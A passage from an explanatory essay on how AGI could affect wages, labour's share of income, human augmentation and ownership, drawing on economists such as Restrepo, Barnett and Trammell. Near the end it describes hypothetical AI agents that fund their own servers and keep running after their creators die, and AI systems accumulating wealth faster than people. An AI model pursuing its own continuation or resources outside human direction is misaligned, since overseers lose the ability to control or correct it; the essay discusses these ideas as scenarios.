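Without AGI, more compute makes people's work more valuable, and the labour share stays at 50%. With AGI, pay stops rising at 5, because above that level compute is cheaper than human labour. In the first row, AGI makes no difference because compute is too scarce to use for replacing people.

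If half the people in this economy stopped working when it had a million units of compute, output would fall by 29% without AGI but by only 0.5% with it. With AGI, workers who threatened to strike would therefore have almost no bargaining power. The title of Restrepo's paper refers to how little output would fall.

People are therefore paid at most what the compute needed to replace them would cost. Those who do supplementary work that companies don't automate earn even less, because so many people can do this work that hiring them costs less than using compute.

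This limit could be high or very low in dollars. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. If replacing a person took 10^16 operations per second, it would require ten H100s. The person could then earn up to $20 an hour if each chip hypothetically rented for $2 an hour, but only up to $2 if each rented for 20 cents. The limit hasn't been falling recently. The podcaster Patel says an H100 costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though the world has far more compute, because better AI models make each chip more useful.

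### How fast could the labour share fall?

Restrepo's model also puts a limit on the share of income that goes to workers:

labour share ≤ human compute / (human compute + all other compute)

Human compute is the total computing power needed to replace everyone. Restrepo gives estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain. At 10^16 per brain, eight billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10^25 operations per second.

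| Total compute (operations per second) | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.999% |
| 8 × 10^25 | 50% |
| 8 × 10^27 | 1% |

The first row uses Restrepo's figure for the world's compute, taken from an estimate for 2023. At that level, the limit would have no practical effect even if AGI already existed. As compute grows, pay stays above zero but labour's share of income tends to zero, and the rest goes to whoever owns the compute.

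In January 2026, the world had more than 15 million H100s' worth of AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is about 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second. Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at the same rate, the limit would reach 50% in about nine years and 1% in about 14.

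These dates don't depend much on which estimate of the brain's computing power is right. At 10^18 operations per second, both dates would be about five years later, and at 10^15, about two and a half years earlier. But AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do many jobs, just as a pocket calculator needs far less than a person to do arithmetic. If 10^14 operations per second were enough, the limit would reach 50% in about four years, though it would still apply only once AI could do all the essential work.

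Other economists have reached similar conclusions. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), people keep a substantial share of income as long as AI is a tool that requires human work. Once AI can do all essential tasks, nearly all income goes to owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that in models of this kind, labour's share of income collapses only if AI can eventually do every job.

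### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce things in the old way. Since they could always do this, the wider economy must pay them at least as much. The argument assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needed land, its members would have to outbid data centres for it.

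Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, that this conclusion is much less certain. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's economy is partly automated and workers already benefit from that. The two-task example shows why the starting point matters. If AGI arrived when the economy already had a million units of compute, pay would drop from 50 to 5, although that is still ten times the pay in the first row.

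Restrepo accepts that pay can drop suddenly. If AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and pay changes smoothly. But if compute is plentiful and AI suddenly becomes able to do the last task that only a certain group of workers could do, their pay falls at once.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would receive the full value of what they add, because the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to change how the economy distributes income. The model assumes that doubling labour and compute always doubles output, but the economy may also need scarce minerals, and people change what they buy as they get richer.

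They also doubt that compute will keep growing so fast. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with a 45-fold increase for more efficient hardware. Slower growth in compute would delay the fall in the labour share, and compute might even stop growing before automation became worthwhile everywhere. But better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to replace a person, which would lower the limit on pay.

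Pay could keep rising if AI also did research. In an extension of Restrepo's model, new technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and human work gains in the same proportion:

growth in pay = growth in compute / *β*

growth in output = growth in compute × (1 + 1/*β*)

The number *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grew 30% a year and *β* were 3, pay would grow 10% a year and output would grow 40%. People would quickly become rich in absolute terms, but they would lose almost all of their share of output.

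### How pay could fall below the cost of living

Barnett expects worse for workers, because he gives much more weight to inputs that nobody can produce more of, such as land. An AI system that can do any job is in effect an extra worker, and extra workers compete for the same land and machines. Suppose the economy has this form:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

The exponents are invented, but they show how much depends on which inputs grow along with the number of AI workers.

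| What grows 1,000-fold | Pay compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour only | 6% |
| Labour and capital | 50% |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% |

Better technology could make up the difference if it improved 16-fold in the first row and twofold in the second. Barnett thinks this may well happen for many years after AGI, so pay could rise at first. But he argues that technology can't improve forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would make the economy about 10^129 times as productive, and that number is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

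Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the survivors became scarce enough to earn more. AI workers would remove this floor. They need energy instead of food, so companies could keep adding them when pay was too low for a person to live on. If companies building data centres also bid up the price of farmland, food would become more expensive.

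In January 2025, Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, not results of the model. He expects people could still live well on other income, such as dividends or public benefits.

Restrepo responds to the problem of scarce land by noting that people own it. Even if wages fell, wages and rents together would rise. That would help a farmer or homeowner, but a tenant with no savings would face lower pay and higher rent.

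Pay can also rise while workers' share of income falls, long before AI can do everything. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that both effects depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace labour. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers pay only if it is above about 3. At an elasticity of 2, for example, workers would earn more but receive a smaller share of income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation in the United States would likewise raise average wages while reducing labour's share, though some workers could end up worse off.

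*AGI Scenarios* describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. If enough tasks always remain too hard for AI, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse once AI reaches it, and may start to fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

### If AI learns to think before it learns to lift

Kording and Marinescu expect a milder outcome, because they think physical work will limit what additional intelligence can achieve. Robots are getting cheaper much more slowly than AI. Between 1995 and 2025, the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000, adjusted for inflation, and the decline is slowing. AI would therefore replace people in thinking work first, and those people would move into physical work.

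As AI takes over thinking work, it affects pay in two ways. Physical workers become more valuable because cheap intelligence helps them, for instance by giving builders better plans. But more people compete for the same physical jobs. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, pay first rises and then falls during this shift. If the amount of AI also doubles every six months, pay rises and then levels off, because adding more intelligence eventually hardly increases output.

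The results depend on how easily thinking can replace physical goods and services, as when a video call replaces a visit. Nobody has measured this directly, so Kording and Marinescu instead used a figure for how easily machines replace workers in American factories. They also chose two other values to illustrate pay rising and then falling, so the simulation shows that early pay gains could reverse, but not how likely this is.

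Kording and Marinescu's argument contradicts Restrepo's less than it seems to. He assumes that machines will eventually do physical work too, and they acknowledge that wages would fall to zero if capital could replace all labour. Restrepo would expect wages to fall only as far as the cost of the compute that people's work saves. Kording and Marinescu consider full replacement unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments might restrict them. If good robots do become cheap, physical work will no longer protect people's pay.

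### Would people pay extra for a human?

Some work might survive even if machines could do it perfectly, because customers want a person to do it. Such work produces human-intrinsic goods, which are goods or services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people pay to watch partly for the human struggle.

Restrepo doubts that this preference will hold up against very good machines. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, though that much compute might be too expensive to be practical.

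In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows that even a weak preference for human work could be enough to keep the labour share high. Suppose people's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods (*K*) and human-intrinsic goods (*L*) as follows:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-intrinsic goods only 1, so people could live quite happily without human work. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before. Prices follow what one more unit is worth to buyers, so the labour share can be calculated from the formula. If the amount of human work stays at 1, the results are:

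| Machine-made goods | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity cuts what they will pay for one more by over half, so total spending on these goods falls. Someone with a warehouse full of clothes and cars would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse of them. Almost everyone with a job would then be a performer or provide some other service that people value because a human does it.

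Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. Beaches, minerals and historical artefacts would stay scarce along with human work, and people would compete for them too. Mining already makes up 1.2% of US output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. Armies and advertisers might never have enough machines, because they want more than their rivals have. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible wouldn't run out of uses for machines either.

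The time it takes to watch human performers also limits demand for them. If machines provided much better entertainment, people might decline a human performance even if it were free, because it would take an evening they could spend on something else. Trammell compares this to offering free rides on slow, bumpy horses, which few people would accept after the novelty wore off.

His strongest argument concerns new inventions. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their money on singers. In fact people spent it on cars, phones and other goods that didn't exist yet. Trammell represents this with a number *N* that rises as people or AI systems invent new goods:

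satisfaction = *N* × (1 − *e*^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

If *N* grows in step with the quantity of machine-made goods, the labour share is 9% when both are 10, 1% when both are 100 and 0.1% when both are 1,000. In the earlier example, which had no new inventions, the labour share was 99% at a quantity of 10. Trammell concludes that human-intrinsic goods will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not stop it.

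Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, is more optimistic. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that people want things from other people because those others are human. He expects AI art to make human art more valuable, and thinks courtship alone could support an economy, since a perfect gift made by a robot won't impress anyone. He also points out that agriculture employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and that people moved into jobs nobody had imagined.

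Thompson's own job, writing a newsletter and making podcasts, illustrates a weakness in the argument. A few stars can supply everyone with newsletters and podcasts, as they can with recorded songs. A preference for humans could therefore make those few rich and leave most people without work. Trammell notes that a labour share kept up by a few top entertainers would hardly change the outlook for typical workers.

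In *What will be scarce?*, Imas offers more evidence and makes a narrower claim. He thinks the labour share may fall as AI improves but will remain substantial, because richer people spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters as well as artists. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is larger for education, entertainment and eating out. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans.

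Imas also tested the preference in experiments. In one, telling bidders that an art print was the only copy raised its value to them by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had been involved. However, people's choices about art prints are weak evidence of how much they would pay for a human accountant.

Trammell replied that how today's rich spend their money is a poor guide to the future. Rich people have probably spent more on human services than poor people since the Dark Ages. Average incomes are now hundreds of times higher, yet the share of spending on human performers is still close to zero. Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. For example, AI might do most of a doctor's work, and patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and support them.

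In a debate that Patel hosted, Imas accepted that labour's share would go to zero if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough and the human sector had nothing similar. Patel added that people buy from both humans and machines, but a machine works the same whether or not a human made its parts. Suppose owners reinvest 80% of all income in more machines, and people spend the remaining 20%. Even if half of that spending went to human-intrinsic goods, the labour share would be only 10%.

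The evidence therefore supports Imas's view, that many people would still find buyers for their work, more strongly than it supports the prediction that labour would receive a large share of income. In a very rich economy, a preference for human workers can sustain millions of jobs that together earn only a small part of total income.

### What employment figures show so far

AI hasn't caused mass unemployment. According to Imas, the employment rate among Americans of prime working age in 2026 is the highest on record except for its peak in 2000. He sees this as a reason to be modest about forecasts. Two centuries ago, the economist David Ricardo correctly predicted that machines would take over many jobs of the time, but he didn't foresee that people would spend the money they saved on new services.

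High employment isn't evidence for Imas over Restrepo or Barnett, however, because their predictions differ mainly on what happens after AI can do every job. Before then, pay and employment can rise in nearly all of these models. In the two-task example, pay rises tenfold before any company replaces a worker. The low US labour share doesn't settle the question either, because most of its decline came before today's AI.

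Workers can also lose pay without the employment rate falling. Telephone companies automated the work of operators between about 1920 and 1940. Imas says most of the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay. A similar change today would appear in the wages of particular groups long before it appeared in total employment.

Kording and Marinescu suggest watching the share of people who work in thinking jobs. In their model, automation can lower wages only if that share falls, though a fall doesn't prove that wages are about to drop. In late 2025, they cited research showing that employers wanted fewer workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while overall demand for workers held up. They saw no sign of a general shift into physical work, so in their model automation should still have been raising wages.

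To choose between Imas's forecast and Trammell's, economists would need to know how much extra customers would pay for a person to do each part of a job. Imas says that nobody has collected this information, and that the main US database of the tasks in each occupation is poor and rarely updated. Surveys could provide some of the information for existing services, but they can't measure demand for goods that nobody has invented yet.

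## Could changing the human brain close the gap?

In Restrepo's model, a worker can't earn more than the cost of the compute that replaces them. If an implant or different genes made someone more capable, replacing them would take more compute, so they could earn more. Augmentation could protect people's share of income as well as their pay, but only if people improved as fast as the world added compute.

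### How fast people would have to improve

Restrepo's limit on the labour share is human compute as a fraction of all compute. If there are *N* people and replacing an average person takes *h* units of compute, human compute is *N* × *h*. With a fixed population, the limit stays the same only if *h* grows as fast as the rest of the world's compute. If that compute grew 2.5-fold a year, close to its recent pace, *h* would have to be about 9,500 times as large after ten years.

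An improvement that happens only once delays the fall in people's share but doesn't stop it. If people become *m* times as capable and compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then:

delay in years = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

| One-off gain in human ability | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 months | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 8.8 years |
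| 100 times | 5 years | 17.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 years | 26.3 years |

Compute that people merely use doesn't count towards *h*, because the rent goes to the chips' owner. People who own chips would receive that rent without changing their brains. So connecting a brain to a powerful computer raises *h* only if the two together can do something better than the computer could alone.

### What brain implants can do so far

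A brain–computer interface records the activity of neurons and translates it into words or actions. In the most accurate systems, surgeons place electrodes in the parts of the brain that control speech or movement. When a paralysed person tries to say a word, their neurons still produce the signals that would normally move the mouth, and software uses these signals to work out the intended sounds.

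The longest trial of such a system at home involves a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used his 256-electrode implant for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, communicating at an average of 56 words a minute. About 53% of his sentences were exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99% of the words right. The implant also helped him keep a full-time job.

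In October 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced a faster result. According to ifeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of the words wrong. The company didn't describe the test, so the participant may have been repeating set sentences. Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for the trial, whose main purpose is to count medical problems over 12 months.

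People usually talk at about 150 words a minute, so these implants restore part of an ability that most people already have. Their speed has improved little since 2023. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares Neuralink's result with two from that year, when a team at Stanford reached 62 words a minute and one at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78. Accuracy has improved much more than speed. Stanford's system got 23.8% of words wrong. Because these systems rely on a person trying to speak, they probably can't go much faster than speech.

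Brain implants may already control a cursor slightly better than a hand can. Researchers measure this control in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026) reports Neuralink's claim that one participant reached 11.32 bits per second, which the company considers better than most people without a disability can do. The man in Card and colleagues' trial reached 2.9, although laboratories use different tests. Neuralink also trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings, after which some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

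### The case for merging with AI

Musk wants brain implants to do much more than restore lost abilities. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he says Neuralink's long-term aim is to improve "the AI human symbiosis by increasing the bandwidth of the communication". If an AI system could communicate at terabits per second and a person only at bits per second, he says, talking to the person would be "like talking to a tree", and even a friendly system would get bored waiting for people to finish their sentences.

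Musk thinks people are already cyborgs, because phones and computers act as an extra layer of the brain. He thinks the connection between the layers is the slow part. He expected implants to reach 100 or 1,000 bits per second in the coming years, and perhaps a million within five years. He also suggests that AI systems might still need people as a "source of will", which would give people influence even if they were much slower than the AI.

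Neuralink's record data rate would have to rise almost 90,000-fold to reach a million bits per second by 2029. Someone with such an implant would still communicate a million times more slowly than an AI system communicating at a terabit per second.

The forecast also assumes that people have much more to say than they can speak or type. Musk himself estimates that people communicate less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. A fast typist can convey about ten times as much, so most people leave most of their existing capacity unused.

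### Is the brain itself too slow?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The unbearable slowness of being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, although our senses take in about a billion. They count only information that changes the result of a task, so how hard a typist presses a key is left out. A typist who writes 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English text contains roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the preceding ones, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

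Other tasks, including ones that test perception and memory, give similar figures. A person solving a Rubik's cube makes complicated finger movements but chooses only a few turns a second. Measured the same way as typing, Neuralink's 75 words a minute is about 6 bits per second, and normal speech is about 12.

Zheng and Meister therefore think faster interfaces would disappoint Musk. Scientific American reports that they call the feeling of having countless thoughts at once "the Musk illusion". *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, calls telepathy with machines "a rather useless product" because people can't take in or produce information much faster than they talk.

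Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics puts the limit on human thought at under 50 bits per second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A second Paradromics article, *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, argues that implants still need to collect data quickly. Jiang (2026) offers a possible reason in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* The signs of an intended word are spread among many noisy neurons, so software may need a huge amount of raw data to recover a few bits reliably.

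That is a good reason to add electrodes, but it doesn't mean people would have more to communicate. Paradromics says its implant can transmit more than 200 bits per second, but this measures how much information the device collects, not how much a person communicates. The company says its first participant used the implant to chat with her grandchildren on the phone in September 2026, but its announcement doesn't say how fast she communicated.

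The best objection to Zheng and Meister is that they measured people who were using their bodies. Jiang points out that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has been able to measure. Even so, a person would have to decide which of these thoughts to send, because a word can be active in the brain when someone is reading it, imagining it or trying not to say it. If an implant produced 1,000 bits per second of possible messages, its user would need to check them, which would take about as long as reading them.

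Sending information into the brain is also difficult. Screens already deliver words about as fast as people can understand them. Jiang doubts that an implant could instantly teach someone to play the piano, since the skill also depends on the shape and strength of the hands. Jiang thinks stimulation might help people learn faster, and doesn't rule out direct transfer of facts.

A better connection could still be worth having. If someone spends a quarter of their working time typing and talking to computers, an instant connection would let them do a third more work. But if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, giving everyone this advantage would delay the fall in people's share by less than four months.

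*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which AI ability grows exponentially. Kitamura assumes that a decision is a person's own only if their brain does the essential part of it. The brain can exchange only so much information with a machine, which limits how much the machine can help without taking over, and in the model AI eventually passes that limit.

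Kitamura suggests adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura's model is based on the assumption that these can grow without limit, though larger ones carry a greater risk that the user becomes a different person. If AI started level with a human brain and improved 2.5-fold a year, a person would need about 97 extra brains' worth of tissue after five years. That would weigh roughly 135 kilograms, so the model is more an estimate of what keeping up would require than a practical method.

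### Choosing embryos

Genetic selection changes the brain before birth. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A company can test a few cells from each embryo and add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict the child's IQ. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest prediction. The expected gain over a random choice is:

expected gain = *k* × *s*

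Here *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos, and *k* is how many standard deviations above average the best one is likely to be. With ten embryos, *k* is about 1.54. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used 7.5 IQ points for *s*, which gives 11.5 points.

This assumes much better predictions than anyone can make today. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates a maximum of about 9 points from ten embryos if a test captures the effects of all common genetic variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of about 6. The formula extends these estimates to other numbers of embryos:

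| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom | All common variants | Sceptic's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 9.8 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, and many couples produce only a few usable ones. According to a reader's comment on Aporia, the company Herasight's online calculator shows a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. That assumes the chosen embryo results in a birth, but many transfers fail and leave parents with their second or third choice.

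All these figures are averages, and individual children would differ widely from their predictions, so parents could never tell whether selection had worked for their own child. According to the sceptic's article, a person's scores on two tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average, which is more than the expected gain from ten embryos.

Within a country, an extra IQ point typically raises a person's income by about 1%. If it raised productivity by the same amount, giving everyone 11.5 points would delay the fall in people's share by less than seven weeks at the recent growth rate of compute. Using the much less reliable figure of 6% per point from comparisons between countries, the delay would be about nine months. In practice the effect would be far smaller, because only about one in 40 American babies is born through IVF. Even if all their parents chose from ten embryos, the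 average IQ of that generation would rise by about 0.3 points.

The children would also need about 20 years to grow up. If compute grew by only 30% a year, there would be 190 times as much of it by then. Shulman and Bostrom, who were not considering a race with AI, wrote that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years.

Shulman and Bostrom thought stem cells could make the effects of embryo selection much larger. Scientists might turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use them to create new embryos, and select again. *Iterated embryo selection* describes this as a way to carry out several generations of selection in a laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds, each choosing the best of ten embryos, might add up to 65 IQ points. No child has been born this way, and the first ones would still take the usual time to grow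 up.

Many people also object to the idea. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then rose sharply.

Gene editing could in theory do more, because it isn't limited to variants that the parents have. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. He had targeted a single gene, but thousands of variants influence intelligence. If each successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. Researchers often don't know which variant in a stretch of DNA causes an effect, and each edit could damage something else.

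Editing an adult's genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but doctors would have to reach billions of brain cells safely. If a gene guides development before birth, changing it in an adult might also do little, because the brain has already developed.

### Copying whole brains

In whole-brain emulation, scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. If the simulation worked, it would have the person's memories and skills and behave as they would. Its owner could copy it and, with better hardware, run it faster than a biological brain. Of all the ways to change people, this one could most plausibly keep pace with growth in computing power.

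Nobody is close to simulating a human brain on a computer. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram doesn't fully show how strong each connection is or how it changes as the animal learns.

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what might happen if emulation worked. Companies copy the best workers as many times as they like, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running another copy. Most emulations descend from fewer than a thousand people, typically run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and live in a few dense cities. The economy doubles about every month.

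In this scenario, unmodified people can no longer earn a living by working, because emulations do the same work for less. They live on what they own, such as land and shares, which can become extremely valuable as the economy grows. Hanson warns that anyone without property, insurance or someone willing to support them could starve.

If an emulation counts as a person, the human population, *N*, is no longer fixed. It can grow along with compute, and people, mostly emulations, could go on receiving nearly all the income from work. But the share going to the eight billion people whose brains nobody had copied would approach zero, just as it would if ordinary AI systems had replaced them.

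The person who was scanned may not gain either. Suppose a lawyer owns a million emulations of herself. If they are the only good lawyers available, she can charge a lot for their work. Once other lawyers have been emulated too, competition pushes the price down to the running costs and leaves her almost nothing. She also keeps ageing in her original body, and her emulations may eventually dispute her ownership of them.

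Emulations would also have to compete with AI systems that don't copy a brain. If an emulation needed 10^16 operations per second and an AI system could do the same job with 10^14, the emulation would cost about 100 times as much to run. Its owner could try to reduce that cost by removing parts the job didn't need, such as childhood memories or a fear of heights, but each removal would make the emulation less like the person it came from.

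### Cyborg horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that augmentation could keep up with AI. On the book's website, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares augmented people to horses fitted with machines in 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car might be possible in principle, but engineers would have built the racing car long before. Starting work on cyborg horses 20 years earlier wouldn't have changed which came first.

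The argument is that enhancing a brain is like building a fast cyborg horse, which requires both a powerful engine and a way to connect it to a living animal. Engineers could build a car sooner, because it doesn't require that connection. Similarly, a computer good enough to make someone's thinking 1,000 times more productive could probably do much of that thinking without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that research on the brain might help AI first. If scientists partly worked out how the brain stores ideas, AI researchers might use that knowledge before doctors could. Even if someone could download experiences and control ten computers with their mind, an AI might do the same with a million computers, 10,000 times faster.

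AI could also make augmentation technologies arrive much sooner by designing better electrodes or predicting the effects of genes. But clinical trials would still take years, while companies can test new software in days.

The analogy leaves out that people can decide how fast to develop AI, whereas horses had no say about cars. If governments halted AI development for decades, people might have time to improve themselves before it resumed. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a halt. They also support making people more intelligent, in the hope that smarter people could help humanity find a way out of the danger, rather than to compete with AI.

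### Augmented and unmodified people

The growth condition applies to an average, so a few people could meet it even if nobody else improved. If 1,000 of the world's eight billion people became a million times as productive as an ordinary person, they would do the work of a billion people, or about 11% of all human work. If they then kept improving as fast as compute grew, humanity might keep its share of income while nearly everyone's individual share fell towards zero.

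Today's methods wouldn't produce differences of that size. If each IQ point adds 1% to income, a child selected from ten embryos might earn about 6% to 12% more than one born without selection. Wealthier parents already give their children larger advantages in other ways. But selected children would pass some of their genes to their own children, who could also be selected, so these differences might grow over generations.

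If every couple selected embryos, the advantage over other people would disappear. If every child gained 7 IQ points, for example, their ranking would stay the same. Society could still benefit from better work and new inventions, but parents who paid for selection to get their child into a particular university would not have improved the child's chances. They might feel they had to pay anyway, because a child who had not been selected would be at a disadvantage.

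Implants could create a sharper divide if they changed how people communicate. Musk says two people could exchange information much faster if both had implants, because anyone without one couldn't absorb the signals fast enough. If the most productive teams worked this way, employers might refuse to hire people without implants for those jobs. So far this is speculation. Only 12 people had a Neuralink implant in September 2025, according to Wccftech, and surgeons don't put such implants in healthy people.

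A method that needed no surgery could spread more widely. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes one that turns brain activity into text. But if anyone could buy such a device, users would compete with one another as the translators did, and much of the benefit would go to their customers and the device's maker.

People with implants would also depend on a company for repairs, software and perhaps a subscription. A maker that knew its users couldn't keep their jobs without the implant could charge them much of what they earned from it. The Intrinsic Perspective points out that hundreds of blind people already have failing or useless eye implants that nobody can repair, because the companies that made them went out of business. Someone who needed a brain implant to compete at work could lose their income if the same thing happened to them.

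## Can people keep their share by owning the machines?

If neither tools nor implants let people keep up with AI systems, people could still own the systems and keep the income they generate. In models where labour's share of income tends to zero, nearly all income ends up going to the owners of computers, robots and land, who today are nearly all people. Whether ownership protects people's position depends on how fast their wealth grows compared with everyone else's, and on whether anyone keeps enforcing their claims to it.

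### Intelligence against a head start

Grace doubts that a more intelligent party always beats a rival that starts with more resources. Besides money, people have allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy, and AI systems may lack all of these.

A simple calculation shows how much a head start in wealth is worth. Suppose people own 95% of all wealth, AI systems own 5%, and the AI systems' wealth grows five percentage points a year faster. With continuous growth, people's share after *t* years is:

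people's share = 1 / (1 + (5/95) × *e*^(0.05 × *t*))

The share is about 87% after 20 years, 72% after 40 and 49% after 60. The next table shows how long it takes to fall to half from other starting points.

| People's starting share | AI wealth grows 1 point faster | 5 points faster | 20 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 294 years | 59 years | 15 years |
| 99% | 460 years | 92 years | 23 years |
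| 99.9% | 691 years | 138 years | 35 years |

If AI systems start with 0.1% of all wealth instead of 5%, people's loss is delayed by only about 80 years in the middle column. A head start doesn't prevent the loss if AI systems' wealth keeps growing faster than people's.

Differences in saving could also make AI systems' wealth grow faster than people's. If both groups earn 8% a year on their wealth, but people spend five of those eight percentage points on living expenses while AI systems reinvest everything, people's wealth grows 3% a year and the AI systems' grows 8%. Among people, Zagorsky found no clear link between IQ and wealth, and suspected that high scorers saved less. People could hire AI systems to invest for them, which would remove much of the advantage of being a better investor, but the advantage of spending less would be harder to remove.

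### Can an AI system own anything?

The calculation assumes that AI systems own wealth, which the law doesn't currently allow. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains that the vast majority of legal systems recognise only natural persons (human beings) and juridical persons, such as companies and governments. *Against Coercion* (November 2026) describes AI systems as the property of the companies that developed them.

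As long as AI systems cannot own property, whatever they earn belongs to a person, company or government, and people's share of wealth stays at 100% however capable the systems become. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects that almost all the money paid for tasks will eventually go to robots "or their owners". People's share would fall if the robots kept that money, but not if it went to human owners.

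Governments could change the rule. *From Slaves to Synths?* argues that a state could almost certainly give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and that other states would then probably recognise it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) want AI systems to have the same rights as companies to make contracts, hold property and go to court.

An AI system might also control wealth without owning it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that raises money, pays for its own servers and keeps running after its creator dies. The paper suggests treating such agents as maritime law treats ships. A court can seize a ship and hear a case against it without finding the owner. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett describes an AI system that serves a billionaire and, after the billionaire dies, keeps doing what it thinks the billionaire would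 have wanted. Official statistics might count the fortune as human wealth for decades, even though no living person was directing it.

If the law stays as it is, the important questions are which people own the AI systems and whether those owners really make the decisions.

### How a few people could end up owning almost everything

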